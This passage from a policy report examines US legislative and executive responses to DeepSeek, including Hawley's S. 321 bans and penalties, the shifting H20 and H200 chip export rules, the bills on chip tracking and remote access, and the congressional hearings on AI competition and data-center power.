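| Investment and lending | One year after enactment | 20 years, if willful | Criminal: $1 million. Civil: $250,000 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

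Some reports mixed up the penalties in these rows. TechInformed (2025) listed a $100 million fine for companies alongside the 20-year prison term when describing the ban on downloading models. *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, applied the $100 million fine to all three bans. In the bill as introduced, that fine applies only to the research offenses, and a company that imported R1 would face a criminal fine of at most $1 million.

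For most universities, losing federal support would be worse than the fine. Anyone who broke the research ban would forfeit federal licenses, contracts, grants and public benefits, and could not receive federal grants or loans for five years. McGuireWoods warned that individuals might lose food, housing and student aid. The government could also sue for three times its losses, plus a further civil fine.

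The bill would also add the research offenses to immigration law's list of "aggravated felonies", for which the government can deport a noncitizen. It counts permanent residents as United States persons, so if a citizen and a green-card holder wrote a forbidden paper together, both would risk a fine. The green-card holder would also risk deportation, even though Hawley's bill sets no prison term for the offense.

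### Four cases

A student in Ohio who downloaded R1 from a server in China after the import ban began would probably be breaking the ban, because R1 is AI technology from a Chinese company. The bill does not define "importation", and a defense lawyer could argue that the word means bringing goods across a border. But the ban also covers intellectual property such as trade secrets, which are seldom shipped as physical goods, so a court would probably include downloads. The student could face prosecution if they knew of the ban, but otherwise would risk only a civil fine. The maximum fine would be $300,000, because the alternative limit is twice the technology's price and R1 is free.

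A student who downloaded R1 from an American website that already had a copy might not be importing it, since the file would only move from one American computer to another. The bill does not forbid owning or using a Chinese model, although McGuireWoods described it as a ban on use, so a student who had downloaded R1 before the bill took effect could keep it. The bill's effect on the app is less clear. Installing the app would be an import, and under a literal reading, pasting an essay into it would be an export, because the essay is a copyrighted work that would go to China, where it could help train a model.

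Under the bill, an American cloud company that already had R1 on its servers could keep offering it to American customers. It could not take newer versions from DeepSeek. It also could not sell access to a customer in Shanghai, because the bill covers cloud computing. It is less clear what the company's engineers could do with the model. Adapting R1 without contacting DeepSeek is probably not research "in collaboration with" a Chinese company. Sending DeepSeek a bug fix might count as collaboration, and also as a direct transfer of research information. Either would expose the company to the $100 million fine and the loss of its federal contracts.

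The clearest violation would be a professor's joint AI paper with a Beijing university, whether the paper was about missiles or crop yields. The professor would face the $1 million fine and the loss of federal grants, and the American university could be liable too if it intentionally helped.

The professor might also face prison. A draft paper is a copyrighted work, so emailing it to Beijing could break the export ban as well as the research ban, and the import ban could cover the version sent back. The research penalties do not expressly replace the others, so a prosecutor could seek up to 20 years in prison for conduct punishable only by fines under the research section.

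The bill is least clear about a researcher who works alone and posts a paper on an American website. The ban on transferring research would probably not apply, because it mostly covers information that goes "directly" to China or a Chinese institution. The export ban does not include that word and makes no exception for published work. Gupta and Reddie argued that if a Chinese institution downloaded an American researcher's public code, the researcher would have exported it. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that the government has previously treated publishing on the internet as an export, according to Neowin's *EFF responds to Republican bill that could jail citizens for downloading DeepSeek*. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write regulations and might exempt published research, but the bill does not require it to.

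### Speech, open science and the cost to American research

Critics came from several political directions. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology told 404 Media that the bill attacked "the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China about AI. The libertarian Mises Institute's *Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act* called it an attempt to stifle free speech and the free market. Ben Brooks, a Harvard research fellow who had run public policy at the model developer Stability AI, predicted a "robust First Amendment challenge" in The Hill's *While China shares AI beyond the Great Firewall* (2025). Such a challenge would be strong if it came from a researcher who wanted to publish a paper, but much weaker if it came from a company that wanted to ship hardware or buy shares.

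Brooks also made a practical objection that is harder for Hawley to answer. Under the bill, American developers would risk prosecution for studying or learning from DeepSeek's models, while developers elsewhere could keep using the weights. Brooks argued that if Americans could no longer publish freely, the rest of the world would come to rely on Chinese technology.

Gupta and Reddie found the same problem in ordinary software. PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, and NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, both contain code from engineers at Chinese organizations. Almost every American AI company uses such libraries, and the bill does not define how much Chinese work would make a library a Chinese product. Even a lenient reading would cover mmdetection, an image-recognition library that a Chinese group created and mostly maintains. American companies often cannot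 say where all the code in their products came from.

Gupta and Reddie also counted joint papers and found that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese ones have an American co-author. Both percentages describe the same joint papers, so the gap shows only that China publishes nearly twice as many AI papers in total. It doesn't support their conclusion that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. The 19% figure matters more, because it gives a rough idea of how much American research the ban would disrupt. It doesn't show how much of that work helps the Chinese military, which a supporter of the ban would want to know.

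The research ban would harm American companies' laboratories in China, since it forbids Americans and the companies they control to do AI research there. Gupta and Reddie gave the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which produced the Swin Transformer, a prize-winning design for image recognition, though they attributed the harm to the investment ban. Hawley might well count that harm as a success, given his complaint about Microsoft. Whether it would be one depends on who gains more from such a laboratory. Microsoft owns the results, but the engineers it trains may later work for Chinese rivals.

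Universities also worried about students. Gupta and Reddie asked whether a university could be liable for "aiding and abetting" if it trained a Chinese student who later went home. Studying in an American laboratory is probably lawful under the bill as long as the student does not also work for a Chinese institution. But many doctoral students are still finishing papers with their old universities. An American supervisor who helped with those papers could break the research ban, and a cautious university might find it simpler not to admit such students.

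Hawley was still defending the bill in April 2025, when he told Export Compliance Daily that recent revelations should make it urgent (*Senator Hopes Bill to Ban AI Exports to China Will Gain Momentum*, 2025). A former Facebook executive had just told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company secretly helped China develop advanced AI. Hawley also cited China's continuing theft of technology, though theft is already a crime. If true, the Facebook claim supports banning American companies from helping Chinese ones, but it leaves the objections about published papers and free downloads unanswered.

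Moolenaar made a more careful case for cutting research ties. His Select Committee had investigated Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners and joint institutes with ties to the Chinese military, and he argued that such work let China exploit research funded by American taxpayers. His SAFE Research Act would deny federal funds to researchers with ties to a "hostile foreign entity", with case-by-case waivers, as Zhang (2025) described in *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with ‘Hostile’ Foreign Ties*. Researchers who cut those ties within 90 days would avoid a five-year bar on funding. The bill restricts federal funding and creates no new crimes, but two university associations still objected to its "enormously broad definitions". The House added the bill to its version of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, but the Senate left it out of its version.

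### One sponsor and one committee referral

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists Hawley as S. 321's only sponsor and records no amendments. Democrats joined him on a letter about chip controls and a later bill on evaluating advanced AI, but not on this bill. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, on which Hawley sits, the day he introduced it. Modern Action, a site that tracks bills, still listed the referral as the latest action in September 2026.

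Some Republicans did not share his view of the problem. Senator John Cornyn of Texas called DeepSeek's open model "good news" because American companies could build on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call but welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Gupta and Reddie predicted in February 2025 that the bill would not pass without heavy changes, and doubted that the government had enough staff to enforce it.

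American companies have since come to depend much more on Chinese models, which makes an import ban more disruptive and, to its supporters, more necessary. A July 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. That seems too high for startups in general, but the letter also gave examples, including an Airbnb chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen and a Cursor coding agent built on Moonshot's Kimi. Major defense contractors use Cursor's tools.

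The release of Kimi K3 that month prompted officials in the executive branch to revive the idea of a ban. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organizations, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Other officials had considered a public warning to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The White House's AI framework did not cover open models, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August.

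Outside government, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argued for restrictions. On the same site, *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed allowing any model, Chinese or not, into the American market if it passed tests for dangers such as help with bioweapons.

If S. 321 expires with this Congress, the Commerce Department can still use the Entity List, which it enforces under the same 2018 law from which Hawley took his bill's 20-year prison term. But the list covers only organizations that officials have named, and officials can license exceptions.

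## The case for tighter chip controls

Five days after introducing S. 321, Hawley and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, signed a narrower demand that the Commerce Department tighten its limits on the AI chips that American companies sell to China. No other senator had sponsored Hawley's bill, but tighter chip controls had support in both parties, and by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defense authorization act. Meanwhile, the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

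### The two letters

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had first written to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, on 29 January 2025. Trump had ordered a review of export controls on his first day in office, and they asked Waltz to consider using it to restrict the H20 and other inference chips, which Nvidia could still sell freely to China (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). They also wanted strict licensing for shipments to countries such as Singapore, unless those governments stopped dealers from passing chips on to China. Singapore had accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter, although Nvidia said most of those shipments went to users elsewhere. That pattern is consistent with smuggling, but also with large companies buying chips through a Singapore office and running them in another country.

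On 3 February, Warren and Hawley wrote to Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, that "DeepSeek is an export control failure" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They asked him to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia wanted Trump to weaken or repeal. They also asked him to restrict the H20 chip, because China's military and police need computing power to run AI as well as to train it. Finally, they wanted rules requiring American companies to check their customers' identities, so that a blacklisted firm could not buy through an alias.

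The senators' last request concerned CXMT, a Chinese memory chip maker that they expected to produce high-bandwidth memory in large quantities soon. AI chips need this memory, and the Biden administration had stopped companies from shipping it to China. The senators asked Lutnick to add CXMT to the Entity List and to apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

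Warren and Hawley blamed industry lobbying for the H800, writing that Nvidia and other chipmakers had delayed the correction of the 2022 rule for over a year while Chinese companies stockpiled chips. That must be an exaggeration, because the correction came only a year and ten days after the original rule, and officials needed part of that time to notice the problem and draft a solution. Lobbying could still have delayed it by months. The senators asked Lutnick to protect the Bureau of Industry and Security from such pressure by hiring senior staff who had never worked for the industry or its lobbyists.

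The two letters differed on which chips DeepSeek had used. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi cited the H20 and the H800, while Warren and Hawley cited the H800 and possibly the H100. The right response from Congress depended on which chip was decisive. If it was the H20, the rule needed to be stricter. If it was the H800, officials needed to update their rules faster. If DeepSeek had H100s, which the 2022 rule already covered, the government needed to enforce that rule.

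Neither pair accepted that a good Chinese model proved export controls useless. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had described the embargo on high-end chips as a major obstacle. His complaint is good evidence that the controls hampered DeepSeek, though not of how much. But the members' reasoning is hard to test, because they took a strong model as a reason to tighten the controls when a weak one would also have supported their case, by showing that the controls worked. Settling the question would require knowing how good R1 would have been if DeepSeek could have bought any chip it wanted, which nobody knows.

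### The H20 is restricted and released

By mid-April 2025 the Commerce Department had reportedly paused a plan to restrict the H20. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025), Warren linked the pause to a $1 million-a-head dinner with Trump, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had reportedly promised to build more data centers in the United States. She said Chinese companies such as ByteDance had ordered more than a million H20s while American start-ups struggled to get chips. Nvidia made the H20 only for China, so the start-ups were not competing for the same chip, but H20s use memory and factory capacity that Nvidia could devote to chips for American customers.

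The administration restricted the H20 that month by requiring a licence for sales to China. Both letters had asked for this, and it was the clearest success either pair had in 2025. In May the administration announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, which Warren and Hawley had wanted to strengthen. The H20 restriction lasted about three months, until Nvidia said on 14 July that it would apply for licences to resume sales.

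Lutnick gave two reasons for the reversal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China*: the United States had offered to release the H20 if China loosened its own restrictions on rare-earth magnets, and the H20 was by then only the "fourth-best chip", comparable to the best from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. The second reason weakens the first, because if Huawei's chips were just as good, China had little need to give up anything for the H20, unless Huawei could not make enough of its own.

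Five senior Senate Democrats objected to any use of export controls as a bargaining tool. In *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), they complained that the administration had given way in trade talks without consulting Congress, three months after it had called the chips a serious security risk. Hawley was milder, calling the decision "not my favorite thing." He told Export Compliance Daily that if the government would not control chips, it would have to control data centers.

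Krishnamoorthi responded with a bill on 22 August. According to congress.wiki, it would require the Commerce Department to approve each shipment of advanced AI chips to China after a security review, and Congress to pass a joint resolution allowing it. Congress struggles to pass laws even on much larger matters, so requiring one for every shipment would amount to a ban with a few humanitarian and diplomatic exceptions.

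### Whether controls help Huawei

Nvidia's main argument against controls is that China will buy the chips from someone else. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports Huang as saying that leaving the world's largest semiconductor market would surrender it to Chinese rivals, whose products can now do much of what Nvidia's do. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead, which helps fund Huawei's next chip. Its engineers also rewrite their software to run on Huawei's hardware, so they have less reason to return to Nvidia. Huang made the same case in positive terms to the Senate in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), where his first principle was that the world's AI should run on American technology.

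Moolenaar had answered this argument in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July 2025, four days after Nvidia's announcement (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). His reply was mostly about quantity. A Commerce Department official had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year, while American companies were expected to deploy more than 14 million. The two totals mix chips of different power, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The H20 orders Warren described would alone have exceeded five years of Huawei's production at that rate, so Chinese companies that lost the H20 could not simply have switched to Huawei in 2025.

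Moolenaar also argued that it did not matter whether the H20 was Nvidia's fourth-best chip, as Lutnick had ranked it, because the controls exist to limit what China has. He said officials should compare it with what Chinese companies could buy at home in comparable numbers. By that test, he argued, the H20 was a large improvement, especially in memory.

Moolenaar also argued that the H20 could be used for training, not only inference. Tencent had reportedly used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model. A separate American rule forbids supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers, and by Moolenaar's figures a cluster of about 4,550 H20s would qualify as one. He thought Tencent had almost certainly used a cluster of that size, but he inferred this from the model, not from a count of the chips.

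His last point was that Chinese companies could use American chips to build strong models and give them away, as DeepSeek had with R1, until the rest of the world depended on them. Nvidia would still have its sales, and AI infrastructure abroad might still use American chips, but it would be running Chinese models. Huang's principle does not distinguish between that outcome and one in which American companies supply both the chips and the models.

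Moolenaar's figures undercut Nvidia's argument for 2025 but not for later years. Nvidia warns that a protected market will let Huawei grow, and a company that makes 200,000 chips one year may make many more after several years of guaranteed customers. If Huawei catches up, the United States will have lost the sales and gained only a delay. Supporters of controls can reply that a delay is worth having if AI is improving quickly, or that China would support Huawei whatever Nvidia sold. They can also try to stop Huawei from growing by restricting chipmaking machines, as Congress is now attempting to do.

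Moolenaar proposed a moving limit rather than a complete ban. The limit would be set slightly above the best chips China could make, so Nvidia could sell better chips as Huawei improved. Nvidia would keep some of the Chinese market, and China would not get a large jump in capability. The hard part would be measuring Huawei's true output every few months, since Huawei has reason to hide it.

### The H200 and the 25% payment

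On 8 December 2025 Trump announced a much larger concession. Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if it paid the United States 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 was only one generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's best line at the time, and Nvidia had not weakened it for China as it had the H800 and H20.

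Hours earlier, the Justice Department had announced that it had broken up a network smuggling the same chips to China. Seven Democratic senators, led by Warren, used the contrast in their Senate Banking Committee (2025) letter of 12 December. They quoted the department's description of the chips as "building blocks of AI superiority" and asked Lutnick whether he agreed. They also asked whether he would approve an H200 licence for DeepSeek, and which law allowed the 25% charge. The question about the charge is serious because Trump called the payment a tariff, and the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports.

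The Commerce Department wrote the policy into a rule in January 2026. It would consider applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to conditions on security and on supply to American customers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose criticism Lawfare reported, thought the conditions could not work. He argued that no permissive policy could be enforced and still protect national security, so the United States should sell China no AI chips at all. A full ban would be easier to enforce than Moolenaar's moving limit, because customs officers would not need to know how good Huawei's latest chip was, but it would also give Huawei the whole Chinese market.

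Chinese customers bought very few H200s after the department granted licences in May. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By December Nvidia had stopped selling them. Chinese companies still bought less advanced Nvidia chips, which brought in $2.4 billion in the company's latest quarter, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

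The weak sales do not clearly support either side. They could mean that Chinese chips have become good enough, as Huang says, or that Beijing has discouraged companies from depending on American ones. Or the most demanding customers may already have had something better, through smuggling or renting Blackwell chips abroad. Whatever the reason, the sales were too small for the approval to have strengthened China much or kept Chinese developers on American hardware.

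### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was the first chip bill to pass either chamber after the H20 reversal. It would have required chipmakers to make advanced chips available to American companies before exporting them to China or another adversary, but it did not ban any sales. The requirement took up Warren's complaint about start-ups. Its effect on China would have depended on supply, because American buyers might have bought every chip in a shortage, but exports could have continued as before in a glut.

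The Senate included the GAIN AI bill in its version of the defense authorization act, which it passed 77 to 20 in October 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The vote was on the whole defense bill, so it does not measure support for GAIN AI. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with the White House's backing, and negotiators removed it from the final act. At a hearing a year later, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it.

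The idea survived in weaker form. Banks's office said the January 2026 rule on H200s had adopted the bill's core principles, in a statement published as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Huang, too, told the Senate that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and be able to buy more of them than anyone else. But the Commerce Department can change its rule without congressional approval.

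### Congress as a reviewer of sales

Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* on 19 December 2025 in response to the H200 decision. The bill would require exporters to get a licence to send covered chips to a country of concern, or to transfer them between users inside one. It would cover any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

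The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving a chip sale to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or the Maduro government in Venezuela. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale with a joint resolution (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*). The department would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for American customers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compared the review to the one Congress has used for foreign arms sales since 1976.

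As with arms sales, the review is weak because the president can veto a joint resolution, and he would probably veto one that blocked a sale his administration had approved. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. In 2019 it passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed them, and the sales went ahead. Mast's bill would let a chip sale proceed unless Congress passed a joint resolution to block it, while Krishnamoorthi's August bill would require a joint resolution to approve it.

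A review can matter even if Congress fails to override a veto, because the department would have to tell Congress about each sale and Nvidia's critics could hold a hearing before the chips left. House Democrats wanted more than a review. The day before Mast introduced his bill, Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California introduced the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (2025), which combined restrictions on countries of concern with easier transfers to approved American companies abroad. Krishnamoorthi and Gottheimer were among its sponsors.

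Banks's Senate version added a prohibition. It would write into law for 18 months Trump's existing policy of not selling the most advanced chips, currently Blackwell and its equivalents, to countries of concern. For weaker chips such as the H200, the department would have to license each export and could not issue blanket approvals. It would first have to certify that the sales would not use up American supply or foundry capacity, or help unauthorized users reach the chips remotely. Banks presented the bill as support for the president's policy, which probably made it easier for Republicans to vote for. The bill would also prevent Trump from offering Blackwell chips to Xi Jinping in a trade deal, as he had offered the H20.

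### Checking where a chip is

A licence requirement does not stop a chip that is legally exported from the United States to Malaysia from being sent on to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to address this. The text on the House Select Committee on the CCP's site would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that each advanced chip have a means of location verification before export. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, which would also require exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with.

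In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy. The chip also needs a secure way to identify itself, or a smuggler could leave another machine in Singapore to answer for it.

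The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July redraft, made this only one of several options. The department could instead accept regular inspections of the data center, or an American company's certification that it still controlled all its chips. These alternatives are easier to introduce, particularly for chips already in use, but an inventory taken every few months would reveal a theft only after the chips were gone.

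The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, later said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

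Foster's account gained support on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement makes it harder for the industry to argue that tracking is impossible, though it can still object that tracking costs too much or is easy to defeat.

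A better objection is that foreign customers may not want hardware that reports to Washington. Groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders in September 2026 to keep Cotton's bill out of the defense act. They argued that even the impression of growing US government control over American technology does harm, an objection that would apply however little the software reported. A worried customer in Riyadh could buy from Huawei instead, if Huawei has chips to spare. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition to the chip bills.

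### Renting chips abroad

Location checks would not stop a Chinese company from using a chip in Malaysia. The company's engineers can rent time on the chip over the internet, send it their data and download the trained model. Because the chip never enters China, rules on exporting hardware may not apply, and a timed message would correctly show that it was in Malaysia. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said at a December 2026 hearing that Chinese developers were reportedly using advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

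The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap by extending export controls to cloud access. Leaders did not include it among the three bills they chose for the defense act, but the AI OVERWATCH text now has language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, on Chinese companies' remote use of overseas data centers.

A rule on cloud rentals would be harder to enforce than a rule on hardware. A cloud provider would have to find out who was behind each account, and a Chinese laboratory could rent through a subsidiary or a friendly start-up. Warren and Hawley raised the same problem in 2025 about chip buyers using aliases, but a cloud customer needs no warehouse and can disappear more quickly. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks, however, so a provider would almost certainly notice a customer of that size. A rule covering only very large rentals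 would therefore be more practical than one covering every user.

### The defense bill of 2026

In July 2026 Senate Republicans agreed to attach AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the MATCH Act with members of both parties, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Under the bill, American officials would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories. If the allies did not do so within 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The main targets are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

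This bill bears most directly on the argument about Huawei. If Chinese factories cannot get the equipment to expand, keeping Nvidia out of China is less likely to create a large rival. The bill would also burden allies the most, because they would lose sales to China. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML could continue to service restricted machines in China with American permission. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

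The defense bill then stalled until after the November elections. By the time Congress returned to it, press reports had weakened Nvidia's position by linking Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought its chips, to possible diversion to China. Huang told the Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep investigating. He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China and said no company could stop it alone. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had cited Singapore as an example of a weak point almost two years earlier.

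Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the bills needed to enter the package, Faisal reported, and leaders expected to release the full text within days. Warren supports all three bills. Some Republicans had suggested in November that stricter controls might win enough votes to override a veto, though Trump would find it awkward to veto the defense budget over chips.

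None of the three had become law by 5 December 2026. If Trump signs the package that month, the ban on Blackwell sales would last until about June 2028, some seven months before his term ends. Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s to China, and Congress would have 30 days to object.

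## The case for outpacing China by building faster

Chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead by slowing China down. President Trump instead responded to DeepSeek by saying that American companies needed to compete harder. He was speaking to House Republicans at his Doral resort near Miami on 27 January 2025, the day of Nvidia's record loss. In April and May, three congressional committees held hearings on how to help American companies compete. Almost everyone said the aim was to beat China, but Republicans mostly wanted fewer rules and more power plants, while Democrats wanted to protect research funding and keep foreign scientists in the country.

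### Trump's "positive development"

Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", but he also said that cheaper AI "could be very much a positive development", according to Townhall, because companies could reach the same solution without spending "billions and billions". He promised to "unleash our tech companies". He also reminded the Republicans that he had revoked Biden's AI regulations the week before so that companies could concentrate on being the best, according to The Daily Wire's *Should Be A Wake Up Call*.

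These remarks support different conclusions. If companies can build good AI cheaply, the country may need fewer new data centers and power plants than it had planned. Yet only days earlier, Trump had announced Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion AI infrastructure program (Meyer, 2025). Stargate was based on the assumption that better AI would need far more computing power.

Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake up call* (2025) gave the usual answer, the Jevons paradox, in which people who use a resource more efficiently end up consuming more of it overall. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same argument. It may be right, but if a new model needs a tenth of the computing power for each answer, total computing use rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers, or for much longer ones, such as those that reasoning models like R1 write.

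Congress was unsure at first what DeepSeek meant for electricity. A House energy subcommittee held a hearing on power demand on 5 March, and Mintz's *Congress Holds Hearing on Energy and AI Data Centers* (2025) observed that DeepSeek had complicated estimates of how much the country needed to invest. Members of both parties asked about data centers, but none indicated that a particular bill was coming.

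### The House Science hearing on DeepSeek

On 8 April the House Science Committee's Research and Technology Subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it. The witnesses were Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Gregory Allen of CSIS, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy group.

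The witnesses warned members not to dismiss China's progress as imitation, according to Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). They said R1 may have built on American inventions, but Chinese companies were also making real breakthroughs and quickly releasing cheap, competitive models. If DeepSeek had only copied, the United States could protect its lead by guarding its models better, but that would not be enough if DeepSeek's engineers had new ideas of their own.

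TechTarget reported three of the experts' suggestions: more federal research spending, continued export controls and a federal framework for AI. A member could therefore support both building faster and restricting exports to China. Some of the concern at the hearing was about the use of a Chinese product rather than the race with China. The Washington Times (2025) described lawmakers as worried about Americans' privacy and security.

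Zoe Lofgren of California, the full committee's senior Democrat, cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was in danger. In her opening statement, Lofgren (2025) said that members had already understood the threat when the committee wrote several bipartisan AI bills in the previous Congress, and that DeepSeek had now made it "plain as day". Stevens (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, mentioned the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that startled Americans in 1957, but qualified it.

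### Power for data centers

The next day the full House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on energy and AI. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, said the idea came from a talk by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In the official record, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), Guthrie argued that the country already had the brainpower and capital to beat China but lacked the energy and the right rules.

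Schmidt used DeepSeek to show how close the race had become. He said that nobody had expected the company and that its model was now on par with some of the best. He told members that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans, could arrive within a decade and that America had to reach it first. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked what would happen if China had the better AI. Schmidt replied that even a six-month lead, though it sounds small, would be almost impossible for a rival to close once AI was improving extremely fast.

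If Schmidt is right, a year spent waiting for a permit could be a serious setback. But DeepSeek fits his argument poorly, because it had started behind and caught up. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, asked where the United States stood after models like DeepSeek. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, answered that it still led in computing power but was probably only level in algorithms, because others had copied American inventions so quickly. Schmidt could reply that the steep part of the curve had not begun, in which case R1 would be weak evidence about who would lead once it did.

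Wang also said China had an "immeasurable lead" in data and asked Congress to set up a national AI data reserve. Scale AI sells data and data services to AI laboratories and the government, so he was recommending more of what his company supplies. He could still be right, but the committee heard no comparable measurement of the data gap.

Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, asked how to protect Americans from Chinese models that might have learned from their personal data or from American AI services. Schmidt said that Chinese open models were hard to regulate and that the industry had found no way to stop distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. He concluded that the best answer was "more offense, not more defense", by which he meant investing to stay ahead. But distillation also weakens the case for building faster. If Chinese developers can train on the answers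 of American models, a better American model gives them better answers to train on, so building faster may not lengthen the lead by much.

Schmidt estimated that data centers would need another 29 gigawatts of power by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. A typical nuclear plant supplies about one gigawatt, and the combined increase would roughly equal the capacity of the country's whole nuclear fleet. According to the record, he also said that many people expect the industry's share of electricity generation to rise from 3% to 99%, probably a slip for 9%. David Turk, deputy energy secretary under Biden, cited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimated that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and expected them to use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The top of that range is nearly double the bottom, a large uncertainty for anyone planning new power plants.

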